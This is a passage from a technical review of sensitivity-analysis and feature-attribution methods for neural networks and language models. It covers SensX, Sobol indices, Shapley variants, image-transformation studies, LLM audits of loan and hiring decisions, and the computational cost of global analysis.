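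Newer methods have beaten the 2021 scores. *Less is More* (2025) reports large gains over RISE on several newer networks. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a method to order image regions and reports a deletion score of 0.147 in 0.016 seconds per image, compared with 0.190 in 0.157 seconds for Integrated Gradients. These numbers aren't comparable with the 2021 ones, which came from other networks. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) goes further and uses the area under the insertion curve as the training objective. Its explainer also did well on other measures, but a high score on the measure a method was trained to optimize mainly shows that the training worked.

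*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), the doctoral thesis of the method's main developer, reports that when real users tried attribution methods, the maps were sufficient for spotting biases in simpler scenarios but "of little use in understanding the models" in complex ones. Neither test in the 2021 paper could have revealed this, because neither involved people predicting what a network would do.

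### SensX: choosing a range and walking to its edge

SensX adapts the Morris method. Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal (2025), in *Sensitivity Based Model Agnostic Scalable Explanations of Deep Learning*, introduced it in a preprint. The journal version came a year later, in *SensX* (Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal, 2026). The procedure in the preprint begins by deciding how far the features may move:

1. Take the smallest box that contains the training data, or a box that an expert supplies.
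2. Draw a smaller box around the input. It extends a fraction δ of each feature's full range in both directions, but never beyond the large box.
3. Run the model on 1,000 random points in the smaller box and record the median output.
4. Repeat this for 50 values of δ from 0.02 to 1, and choose the value beyond which the median hardly changes.

SensX then draws random endpoints in the chosen box and takes a Morris walk from the input to each, changing one feature at a time in random order. A feature's score is the average of its absolute elementary effects over all the walks.

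The difference from the original Morris method is that every walk starts at the input being explained. For the worked function, with endpoints drawn from the whole cube, the scores are:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SensX from (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| SensX from (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Morris walks from random starts | 1 | 2 | 2 |

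Starting from the origin, x2 has no effect if it moves before x3. If x3 has already moved, the absolute effect of x2 is four times the distance of x3 from zero, and this effect averages 2. The two orders are equally likely, so x2 scores 1. SensX therefore detects the interaction that the gradient misses. At both inputs, its scores lie between those of the gradient and the global Morris method.

The scores depend on the box that contains the endpoints. If each coordinate can range from −h to h, the scores from the origin are (1, h, h), so x1 ranks first when the box is narrower than the cube (h < 1) and last when it is wider. This is correct, since the product matters more for larger changes, but it makes the rule for choosing the range crucial.

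That rule fails here because the outputs at the origin are spread evenly around zero for every δ, so the median never changes and the rule chooses a range of zero. Aggarwal and colleagues treat a range of zero as a sign that the method isn't valid for the chosen output. That warning is misleading here, because moving x2 and x3 can change the output by 4 in either direction. A rule that tracked the spread of the outputs as well as the median would detect this change.

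Aggarwal and colleagues say SensX has the advantage of needing no arbitrary reference input. It does avoid a single baseline such as a black image, but drawing endpoints evenly from a box is still a choice of reference inputs, though a less arbitrary one. The score also depends on the input's units, because an elementary effect is the change in output per unit of input. As the preprint defines the score, measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies income's score by 1,000.

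### Tests on data with known answers

In their preprint, Aggarwal and colleagues compared SensX with SHAP on four artificial data sets with ten features each, where the features that determine the labels are known. In one of them, a switch feature decides whether the first four features or the next four determine the label. They counted how often each method's top-ranked features were all relevant. SensX had higher median accuracy in every comparison, by up to 52%, and ran 21 to 158 times faster.

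The journal paper reports a different measure on a benchmark whose relevant features vary from input to input. SensX's top two features were correct 95% of the time, compared with 58% for the best version of KernelSHAP or Integrated Gradients.

The switch function that Amoukou and Brunel used against SHAP helps explain such a gap. It equals x1 + x2 when x6 is negative and x3 + x4 when x6 is positive. For an input with negative x6, SensX walks across the whole range give x1 and x2 scores of ¾ each, and x3 and x4 ¼ each. Shapley values multiply these shares by the features' values, so an inactive feature with a large value can outrank an active one, whereas SensX always ranks x1 above x3.

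SensX is therefore better than SHAP at finding which features a model is using near an input. But SHAP is less accurate partly because it measures how much each feature contributes to the difference from the average prediction, and a feature close to its average contributes little. SensX also assigns importance to inactive features, which is just as misleading for someone who knows that the switch will stay where it is.

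### Faces

The preprint's largest test uses vision transformers that recognize smiles and eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. Each image has 150,528 features (224 × 224 pixels in three colors), and SensX scored all of them. A walk took up to 7 minutes and 10 GB of memory on one A100 GPU. SHAP would have needed at least 33 TB of memory to score every color value separately, but people who use SHAP or LIME on images normally score patches.

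The highest-scoring features were around the mouth for the smile network, and around the bridge of the nose and the frames for the eyeglasses network. Aggarwal and colleagues then replaced only the top-ranked features of a test image with random values. The median confidence in "smiling" fell below 50% when they replaced 1,514 features (1% of the total), and the median confidence in "eyeglasses" did so when they replaced 38,579 (26%).

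These tests of large changes show that the smile network needs an intact mouth region, but not what it would do if the person stopped smiling. Independent noise turns the mouth into colored static, which no face has, and the network must still choose one of its two possible answers. Noise is also a poor guide to how much of the image has to change, since taking the glasses off would probably alter far less than 26% of it. The X-ray study gave stronger evidence by swapping real side markers.

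In both networks, adding noise to a well-chosen subset of features unexpectedly lowered the confidence more than adding noise to all of them. Noise in the rest of the picture therefore partly restored the prediction, an interaction that scores for single features can't represent.

The maps also contained a grid. Features on the borders and at the centers of 16 by 16 pixel squares scored higher than their neighbors. Vision transformers cut images into patches of exactly this size, and Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that training biases the network toward certain positions within a patch. The journal paper also reports this pattern. It is a useful discovery about the network, although Wróbel and colleagues also saw patch-shaped grids in gradient-based maps, which take much less computation. The grid's importance for real photographs is less clear. A change of lighting or expression affects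 neighboring pixels together, so extra sensitivity to individual pixels on a patch border may have little influence on the network's response.

### Genes and tissue

The preprint's third study uses networks that identify 21 types of lung cell from the activity of 56,239 genes. For all but one type, randomly changing the 284 top-ranked genes, 0.5% of the total, lowered median confidence below 50%. The changes covered only 10% to 25% of each gene's range. This is a more demanding test than the one on faces, because the changes are smaller and can't make a gene's activity negative. But genes work together, and SensX changes each one independently, so many of the altered cells would still be biologically impossible.

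When Aggarwal and colleagues grouped the cells by their SensX scores, each of the 25 groups contained only one cell type. They take this as a sign that the networks learned different genes for different types. But they had trained a separate network for each type, so the groups could reflect differences between the networks instead. Their finding that three related types of blood-vessel cell shared many important genes is more convincing, because a separately trained network identified the genes for each type.

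The journal paper also applies SensX to a system for spatial transcriptomics, the measurement of gene activity at different places in a slice of tissue. The system chains several models together, so gradients can't pass through the whole system, and according to Aggarwal and colleagues, neither KernelSHAP nor Integrated Gradients could be applied. SensX showed that the system relied on grid artifacts from image preparation and was biased toward lightly stained regions. This is probably the best use of the method so far, because a developer who learns that a preprocessing artifact affects the output knows what to fix without needing to know how the system would respond to a realistic change in the tissue.

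The journal paper also reports that SensX did best on the cell classifiers in a test that disturbs the top-ranked genes. This test, like deletion, favors methods that make the same kind of change it does, so the result is weaker evidence than the discovery of the artifacts.

### What absolute effects hide

Taking absolute values keeps opposite effects from canceling, which is how SensX detects x2 at the origin, but it also discards their direction. Both x1 and x2 score 1, even though the effects of x1 are all positive and those of x2 are a mix of positive, negative and zero. For the loan applicant, SensX would give income the same score whether a raise helped, hurt, or did either depending on the applicant's debts.

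Averaging the signed effects as well takes no extra forward passes, because every walk already contains them. From the origin, the signed averages are (1, 0, 0) and the absolute averages are (1, 1, 1), so only x1 has an effect with a consistent direction. Aggarwal and colleagues mention that SensX can report the mean and spread of the signed effects, as Morris did, but they publish only the absolute averages.

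### Glocal Shapley values

Borgonovo and colleagues combine local and global analysis in another way. They fix some features at the values of one individual, let the others vary over the population, and use the term *glocal* for the result. By their definition, SHAP with background data is already glocal. They also study a squared version, in which the value of a set of features S is

v(S) = (E[f | x_S] − E[f])²

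For one individual, the value of a set of features is the squared distance between the average prediction for people who share the individual's values for those features and the average prediction for everyone. Each feature's score is its Shapley value, computed from these squared distances. Averaging the scores over the whole population gives the Shapley effects, which are a global measure.

For the worked function at (1, 1, 1), the scores are 3.67, 10.67 and 10.67, which sum to 25, the square of the output. At (−1, 1, 1), where the output is 3, they are −1.67, 5.33 and 5.33. The negative score means that x1 brings the prediction closer to the average. Its sign doesn't indicate whether x1 raises or lowers the output, because x1 lowers the output both here and at (−1, 0, 0), where its score is +1.

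Borgonovo and colleagues applied this to a neural network that predicts the health insurance premiums of 986 people from ten features. Age mattered most over the whole data set, but a past organ transplant mattered most among people aged 30 to 40. Part of this difference is expected, because age varies little within such a group and can't explain much. Still, someone who looked only at the global ranking would misjudge what distinguishes premiums within this age group.

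Comparing each person with an imaginary policyholder who has the average value of every feature shows whether a feature raised or lowered that person's predicted premium. In this comparison, age lowered the predicted premiums of people under 30 and raised those of people over 50. The glocal scores explain why a person's prediction differs from the average. They don't show how the prediction would change if that person lost weight. To find that out, the insurer would have to run the model with the new weight.

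De Carlo, Parimbelli and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing δ-XAI*, turn the distribution-based index into a local score that measures how much more probable a prediction becomes once a feature is fixed at its actual value. In one of their examples, the model is 1000·x1 + 50·x2 + 50·x3, every feature is normally distributed around 0, and the input is (0, 0, 2), so the output is 100. SHAP attributes the output entirely to x3, because x1 and x2 are at their averages. The new score ranks x1 first, because an output near 100 is about five times as likely when x1 is 0 as it is overall.

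This identifies a feature that SHAP misses and that would dominate any large change. But De Carlo and colleagues tested the score only on small linear models. The score also measures how typical an output is rather than how the output would change. In this example, x1 would have the same score if its coefficient were −1000, even though raising x1 would then lower the output.

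## Global analysis over a few named factors in images and prompts

SensX produced 150,528 scores for a single photograph, but none corresponded to a change that a photographer could make. An analyst who wants to study the effect of lighting can vary the lighting directly. The inputs to the analysis are then a few *factors*, which are properties that a person would name, such as the rotation and brightness of a picture or the income and job stated in a loan application.

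The design has five steps:

1. Name the factors.
2. Give each factor a range and a probability distribution. An applicant's income might run from its current level to double that.
3. Draw values for all the factors together, and turn each draw into an input by editing a picture or filling in the blanks of a text template.
4. Run the model on every input and record the output of interest.
5. Compute the indices from the outputs.

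With ten factors and N = 1,000, the two-table scheme takes 1,000 × (10 + 2) = 12,000 model runs. Scoring every color value of the photograph the same way would take about 150 million runs.

Let ξ be the list of factor values and T(x, ξ) the edited version of a starting input x. The analysis studies the function g(ξ) = f(T(x, ξ)), which has one input per factor, regardless of how many features the model f takes. The factors can be independent even when the features aren't. For example, brightening a photograph changes all its pixels together, so neighboring pixels stay similar.

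A factor can also turn an interaction between features into a simple effect. In the worked function, a factor that sets x2 and x3 to the same value has a first-order index of 0.81, as the tied inputs did earlier.

### Image transformations and polynomial chaos

Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, applied this design to two classifiers that inspect manufactured parts. Instead of using two tables, they fitted a *polynomial chaos expansion* to the model's response. This is a weighted sum of polynomials in the factors:

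g(ξ) ≈ Σ c_α Ψ_α(ξ)

Each Ψ_α is a product of polynomials in single factors, and c_α is its coefficient. The polynomials are *orthogonal*, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero over the distribution of the factors. The cross products therefore vanish from the variance, as they do in Hoeffding's decomposition, and each polynomial except the constant adds c_α² times its own average square. To find the share of a set of factors, add up the contributions of the polynomials that involve exactly those factors and divide by the total:

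S = Σ c_α² E[Ψ_α²] (polynomials in exactly those factors) / Σ c_α² E[Ψ_α²] (all except the constant)

The worked function is already in this form. Its polynomials are x1, with coefficient 1 and average square 1/3, and x2·x3, with coefficient 4 and average square 1/9. They contribute 1/3 and 16/9, which gives the same shares as before, 0.158 and 0.842. An expansion in three factors with all terms up to degree 2 has ten coefficients, so ten well-placed runs are enough to recover these shares exactly, whereas the two-table scheme gave only rough estimates after thousands of runs. A real network isn't a low-degree polynomial, so the fit needs more runs and leaves some error.

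Polynomials can take values outside the 0 to 1 range of probabilities, so Bahr and colleagues fitted the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In the resulting indices, a rise in probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91, although only the second would matter to most users.

Their first classifier was a ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on photographs of aluminum welds to recognize good welds and five kinds of defect. They took one photograph and made 1,000 versions of it, with brightness between 0 and 2 times the original, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, and tilt of up to 20 degrees either way. The total indices below are sums of the shares they published:

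| | Brightness | Rotation | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Tilt matters most, and interactions account for 35% of the variance. In Bahr and colleagues' table, 0.03 is the interaction between brightness and rotation, although they describe it as the influence of each factor. The brightness range includes 0, which turns the picture black, so some of the influence of brightness may come from pictures too dark to show a weld.

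The second classifier checks brand emblems in BMW's factories. For this one, Bahr and colleagues took 100 real photographs instead of editing images, using a rig they built with a camera and an adjustable lamp. They turned the emblem through a full circle and varied the light from 0 to 7,000 lux. Brightness accounted for 0.23 of the variance, rotation for 0.37, and their interaction for 0.40.

Real photographs avoid the artifacts of software edits, and the expansion is most useful when every run takes manual work, as it did here. But the fit was much worse than for the welds, with a relative error of 0.23 compared with 0.06. If the expansion includes every combination of powers up to the stated limits of 6 and 5, it has 42 coefficients to estimate from 100 photographs. The large interaction is plausible, since an emblem may be hard to read only when it is both dark and turned, but the interaction's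 size is uncertain.

Each of these analyses also describes one starting object, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether the indices would be similar for others. The worked function shows how different they can be. Suppose the analyst lists only x1 and x2 as factors, so that x3 keeps its value from the starting input:

| Value of x3 | Index of x1 | Index of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
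| 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

### Many edits at once, inside the network

Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, also let the photograph vary. They studied AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, three older networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In one set of edits, they erased a rectangle, sharpened the image, shifted its pixels around the frame, blurred it and removed its color. In the other, they changed brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, mirrored and rotated the image, and blurred an oval patch.

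Three more variables were the photograph's class, whether it came from the training data, and the order of the edits. Order matters because rotating the photograph also tilts any rectangle already erased from it.

They first applied each edit alone and measured the share of photographs that each network classified correctly:

| Edit | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 69% | 70% |
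| Hue | 34% | 52% | 55% |
| Color removed | 34% | 55% | 56% |
| Rectangle erased | 40% | 59% | 57% |
| Mirrored | 56% | 69% | 70% |

They then combined the edits and computed Sobol indices for the activations of units inside the networks. They used Shapley effects for a version of the experiment in which random switches turned edits on and off, because an edit's settings then depended on its switch.

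In deeper layers, the edits explained less of the variance and the class of the photograph explained more. This is desirable in a classifier, but some deep units still responded strongly to simple edits. Mirroring clearly affected the internal activations but hardly changed the accuracy, so a high index inside a network doesn't imply an effect on its decisions. The order of the edits had low first-order indices but high total indices, so it acted almost entirely through interactions with other factors.

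Kharyuk and colleagues checked the indices by disturbing the activations that each index marked as sensitive to an edit. For blurring, erasing, hue and color removal, disturbing the activations chosen by first-order indices or Shapley effects tended to disrupt predictions most on images with that same edit. Total indices mostly failed this check, perhaps because they include interactions with all the other edits.

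The analysis also found that the AlexNet output classes most sensitive to erasing included "screen", "television" and "monitor", which are objects that contain a blank rectangle.

### Hotels, loans and college admissions

For a language model, the starting input is usually a template with blanks. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve models to choose among five invented hotels. They drew each hotel's attributes and its place in the list independently at random. For each attribute they report the average change in the probability of a recommendation when that attribute changes and all the others vary:

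| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Top guest rating | +31.6 |
| High price | −30.0 |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 |
| More reviews | +8.3 |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 |

Several of these models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so the numbers may not hold for current ones. The result is useful because of its form. A hotel manager can read the table without knowing anything about variance, and the table shows the direction of effects, which Sobol indices don't.

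The averages can still hide interactions, because opposite effects cancel out. Baig and colleagues also varied the traveler described in the prompt and found that a high price had the most negative effect when the prompt described a family on a budget.

When asked to explain their choices, the models gave reasons that only partly matched the measured effects, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. The number of reviews and list position affected the choices even though the explanations didn't mention them, so asking a model what influenced its choices doesn't replace the experiment.

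Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used Sobol indices for decisions about loans. They turned 1,000 records of German borrowers into short written profiles and asked four small open models whether each borrower was a "Good" or "Bad" credit risk. The output of interest was the probability of "Bad" divided by the combined probability of the two words. With gender left out of the profiles, these were the first-order indices:

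| | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Fin-Llama3, a finance model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Length of employment | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Checking account | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Sum of the five highest indices | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.15 |

The same three variables have the highest indices for every model, and all three are sensible for a lender to consider. But for three of the models, the first-order indices of the top five variables alone add up to more than 1, which is impossible if the inputs are independent. Cyberey and colleagues caution that the indices assume independence, while some variables in the records are correlated, such as age with housing and job with length of employment. Because the shares therefore overlap, an index of 0.33 doesn't mean that credit history alone is responsible for a third of the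 variance, though the ranking of the leading variables may well be right.

In a second task, three of the models decided whether a university should admit an applicant. Grades had an index of 0.41 for Llama, 0.50 for Qwen and 0.63 for Ministral. The number of recommendation letters, the number of clubs and the choice of university each had an index of 0.07 or less. The four indices for each model add up to between 0.51 and 0.72. If the four factors were independent in this task, interactions account for most of the rest, perhaps because letters help only applicants with good grades. Total indices would show which factors interact, but Cyberey and colleagues report only first-order indices.

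The paper is mainly about bias. It compares three ways of changing an applicant's gender: stating it, inserting a first name, and *steering*, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activations to strengthen its representation of "female" or "male". The Sobol indices are used to check for side effects, because a clean change of gender should leave the influence of credit history and the other variables unchanged.

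On the loans, steering changed no leading index by more than 0.01, and stating the gender changed none by more than 0.02. But inserting names raised Qwen's index for the checking account by 0.07, from 0.15 to 0.22, although nothing else in the profile had changed. The pattern is less consistent for admissions, where steering lowered Ministral's index for grades by 0.04 or 0.05, more than inserting names did.

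The three methods also give different estimates of the effect of gender. For Llama, stating that the applicant was a woman lowered the predicted risk by 0.7 percentage points, while steering lowered it by about 5. Inserting the most strongly gendered names lowered it by 4.3 points, but the average difference shrank to 0.5 when the sample also included names with up to a 60–40 split between the sexes. For the finance model, stating the gender and inserting names had opposite effects. A complete description of the factor must therefore include how the analyst changes the prompt or the model.

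### Noise from sampled text

In the loan task, Cyberey and colleagues could read the probabilities of "Good" and "Bad" directly. But analysts often see only the output text, which the model samples token by token, so the same prompt can give different answers. This noise distorts the indices.

Suppose the noise has variance s². The numerator of the total index is half the squared difference between two outputs. Each output carries its own noise, so the numerator grows by s² for every factor, including those that do nothing. If the noise in the worked function has the same variance as the real signal, the total indices become:

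| | x1 | x2 | x3 | A factor with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| With noise | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

First-order indices shrink instead, with the index for x1 falling from 0.16 to 0.08. When answers are yes or no, the noise can be far larger than the signal. If the factors spread the chance of approval evenly between 40% and 60%, the noise variance in single answers is about 74 times the signal variance.

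Averaging ten answers per prompt divides the noise variance by ten but takes ten times as many runs. Running one of the tables twice takes less computation. The differences between repeated outputs give an estimate of s², which is then subtracted from the numerators and the total variance. With ten factors and N = 1,000, the repeat raises the number of runs from 12,000 to 13,000. The correction removes the bias, but the estimates still scatter more than they would without noise.

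Many analysts set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model samples its answers, to zero. This reduces the noise, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that it doesn't guarantee identical answers, and that two of the services they used added randomness they couldn't control.

### Testing whether a changed prompt shifted the answers

Free text has no obvious variance to divide. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, ask a simpler question, whether a changed prompt shifted the distribution of answers at all. Their test has four steps:

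1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed one.
2. Convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the answers are. One set of similarities compares the original answers with each other, and a second set compares original answers with new ones.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets of similarities are. This distance is the effect size.
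4. Shuffle all 2k answers into two random groups many times, and count how often the shuffled groups give an effect size at least as large. That fraction is the p-value.

They tried this with a medical question preceded by an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now old, none of the four medical roles shifted the answers significantly, but most of the non-medical roles, such as comedian and child, did. Smaller models often did not show this pattern. For Gemma-2-9B, for example, three medical roles shifted the answers significantly and no other roles did.

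The effect sizes are hard to interpret without the p-values, because even two samples of answers to the same prompt would differ somewhat. For GPT-4, "medical practitioner" had an effect size of 0.25 and "child" had one of 0.27, and neither was significant.

A significant result also doesn't show what changed. An answer that approves a loan and one that rejects it may use nearly the same words and have similar representations, so when the output is a decision, comparing approval rates directly is better. If the test finds no significant difference, there may have been too few samples to detect one.

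The same researchers apply the idea to single words in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025). They replace each token with others of similar meaning and measure how far the distribution of answers moves. The resulting rankings correlated only weakly across seven models, at 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and at most 0.44 for any pair. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because the correlations fluctuated until the number of samples was large.

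This version makes small changes to one token at a time, so it can't find two words that matter only together. For future work, Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the variability of the answers among several sources.

### Swapping components inside a transformer

The factors can also be parts of the model. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, divided GPT-2 small into 24 components, an attention block and an *MLP* (a block that processes each token separately) in each of its 12 layers. They applied activation patching to one component at a time, taking the replacement activations from a similar prompt, and measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. The average squared change, divided by twice the variance of that preference, has the same form as a total Sobol index. They then repeated the measurement, replacing the activations with zeros.

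On a factual recall task, the MLP in the first layer ranked first when components were scored by swapping their content. It ranked between 9th and 13th on three standard scores, including zeroing and the corrected form of attribution patching. Its index was 2.3 times as high for swapping as for zeroing, so giving it the wrong content did more damage than removing its content. On a task about who received an object, the same MLP was more sensitive to zeroing than to swapping. A component's importance depends on what replaces its content, just as a feature's importance depends on the baseline.

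A true Sobol index can't exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues treat a value above 1 as a warning that the replacement has pushed the model off-distribution, and they don't interpret that component. This check would miss an unrealistic replacement with a small effect.

### Factors nobody listed and side effects of the edit

Varying named factors comes closer to answering the loan applicant's original question than any score for single features. The analyst can change income and debts by large amounts while keeping each altered application one that a real person might submit, and the results are in terms the applicant understands. However, the analyst has to choose the factors, and the model may respond to something that isn't among them.

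List position is a good example, because people don't usually think of it as a property of a hotel or a job candidate. Baig and colleagues included it and found that being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average, and far more for one model. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied the applicants' names to signal race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. But being listed first raised candidates by 0.11 places in the ranking, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error.

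Prompt wording may also belong on the list of factors. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, write that changes that don't affect a prompt's meaning can cause "dramatic fluctuations" in performance. The two audits found less sensitivity to wording. The hotel results were stable across nine phrasings, and new wording made no detectable difference to the comparison between racial groups in hiring. The easiest way to find out whether wording matters is to add it as one more factor, which takes only N more runs.

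Varying all the factors together has another advantage with language models, which can often recognize a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that differed only in name, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. That fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality. Changing one factor at a time resembles the name-only test, while a global design resembles the one where quality varied too.

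An edit meant to change one factor can also change others. Rotating a photograph in software leaves empty corners, and cropping them away, as Kharyuk and colleagues did, also removes part of the scene. A name suggests social class as well as race, and Vohra and Ravikiran note that their design can't separate the two.

In text, changing one stated fact can alter what the reader infers about others. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) studies this in surveys where people choose between political candidates with randomly assigned attributes. A candidate's other attributes can affect voters' beliefs about the candidate's party. If the survey also states the party, it measures the effect of each attribute with the party held fixed, which excludes any effect through beliefs about party. Aklin and colleagues propose a further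 experiment that measures how one attribute changes beliefs about another.

The same problem arises with a loan application. If the prompt gives a job but no income, changing "cashier" to "manager" may also raise the income the model infers. The index for the job excludes this effect when the prompt states the income. An applicant who expects a promotion to bring a raise needs to know the combined effect, so the analyst should change the job and the income together, as one factor.

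## What global analysis costs on a neural network

A method's cost depends mainly on whether it has to change every feature separately. This table counts forward passes for ten named factors, for the 121 cells of the Sobol attribution grid, and for the 150,528 color values that SensX scored in one photograph:

| Method | 10 features | 121 features | 150,528 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
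| Integrated Gradients, 50 points | 100–150 | 100–150 | 100–150 |
| KernelSHAP, 100 background rows, fewest possible subsets | 1,000 | 12,100 | 15 million |
| One Morris walk | 11 | 122 | 150,529 |
| Ten Morris walks | 110 | 1,220 | 1.5 million |
| Sobol indices, N = 32 | 384 | 3,936 | 4.8 million |
| Sobol indices, N = 1,000 | 12,000 | 123,000 | 150.5 million |

The gradient rows count a backward pass as one or two forward passes. These counts don't grow with the number of features, although each pass takes longer on a larger input. The KernelSHAP row gives the minimum count. Its regression has d − 1 free coefficients for d features, so it needs at least d − 1 subsets. In practice people use more, as in the earlier explanations of borrowers.

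### Features and repetitions

The Morris method takes r(d + 1) passes with r walks, and the two-table scheme for Sobol indices takes N(d + 2). Both counts grow linearly with d, so the large gap between them in the table comes from N being much larger than r.

Estimating total Sobol indices takes almost the same runs as the Morris method. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) describes a design called *winding stairs*. One version starts at a random input and redraws one feature at a time until every feature has a new value, which takes d + 1 passes. The squared changes in output then estimate the total indices, as in the two-table scheme.

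Total indices need more repetitions than mean absolute effects because they square each change, which gives more weight to occasional large ones. In the worked function, the estimate for x2 is two standard errors above the estimate for x1 after about 5 Morris walks or 20 winding stairs, both far below 1,000. A much smaller N may therefore be enough to rank the inputs, although accurate values need a large one.

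The number of repetitions needed also depends on the function. Hoyt and Owen's formulas give the error in the sum of all the total indices. If the function adds ten independent, normally distributed inputs with mean 0, the standard error falls to 10% of the sum of the indices after 20 repetitions. If it multiplies them, the function is a single ten-way interaction, and the same accuracy takes about 590,000 repetitions, even when every feature gets its own fresh runs.

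This complicates the common advice that Sobol indices work only for tens of inputs. For example, *A Comparison of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Explainable AI* (van Stein, Raponi and colleagues, 2022) offers software that leaves out Sobol indices for more than 64 inputs or fewer than 50 samples per input. The advice is sensible for slow simulators. If each run takes an hour, analyzing ten inputs with N = 1,000 would take 500 days.

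Networks are much faster. Sobol attribution took 6.4 seconds per photograph, at about 600 passes per second. At that speed, scoring every color value separately would take a little over two hours with N = 32 and almost three days with N = 1,000. Hoyt and Owen computed total indices for all 784 pixels of a network that reads handwritten digits. They used one or two million repetitions for each of 13 input distributions, about 12.6 billion passes in total through a small network. The limit of tens of inputs therefore comes from how long slow models take to run, not from the indices themselves.

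### How much interaction networks contain

Hoyt and Owen wanted to find the network's *mean dimension*, the average number of features in the terms of its Hoeffding decomposition, weighted by each term's share of the variance. The variance share of a three-feature term counts toward three total indices, so the mean dimension equals the sum of the total indices. For the worked function it is 0.158 × 1 + 0.842 × 2 = 1.84.

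A low mean dimension limits how much of the variance can come from interactions. Suppose single-feature terms account for a share s of the variance. All the other terms contain at least two features, so the mean dimension is at least s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − s, which means s is at least 2 minus the mean dimension. Similarly, interactions among k or more features can account for at most (mean dimension − 1)/(k − 1) of the variance.

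The digit network computes a raw score for each digit, and a softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities. The raw scores had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 1.92, so interactions among 100 or more pixels accounted for less than 1% of their variance. The probabilities had higher mean dimensions, from 2.8 to 36 when each pixel's values came from real images of one digit. Hoyt and Owen point out that softmax exponentiates the scores, turning sums into products. Explaining the raw score can therefore make a global analysis easier as well as avoid saturation.

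Some of their estimates of mean dimension for the probabilities were impossible. With random gray pixels, the estimate for the digit 1 was 4,109, although a function of 784 pixels can't have a mean dimension above 784. The probability of a 1 hardly varied on such images, so the calculation divided by a variance close to zero.

Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, measured three older networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes:

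| Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.2% |

Neighboring pixels are correlated, so Hahn and colleagues varied the strength of uncorrelated patterns that add up to an image. They added a layer in front of each trained network to turn the patterns back into pixels. Uncorrelated patterns can still depend on one another, so these figures only approximate the mean dimension. The figures are also for the log probability of the correct class, so they aren't comparable with the digit network's.

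Larger networks had more interaction, up to a point. Within the ResNet family, the mean dimension rose from 6.1 with 18 layers to 7.7 with 50, then hardly changed up to 152 layers. In smaller networks, Hahn and colleagues traced most of the growth to the nonlinear activation functions.

Even the largest of these values is tiny compared with the number of features, which affects how hard the features are to rank. The average total index is the mean dimension divided by the number of features, d, so it would be about 0.00005 for a network with a mean dimension of 8 and 150,528 features. A few repetitions can separate a feature with ten times the average index from one with a tenth of it, but not two neighboring pixels with nearly equal indices.

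### Grouping features

Changing features in groups reduces computation the most, because the number of groups then replaces d. Grouping a photograph's 150,528 color values into 121 cells cuts the computation for Sobol indices by a factor of about 1,200.

Van Stein and colleagues tested grouping on a network that predicts a trait of simulated plants from 27,205 positions in the genome, 20 of which affected the trait. Ten Morris walks over the separate positions took 272,060 passes. Changing neighboring positions together in blocks of 200 reduced this to 1,390 passes, and the results agreed with the full analysis. All the major peaks in the scores were at or near relevant positions, but some relevant positions were in regions with low scores.

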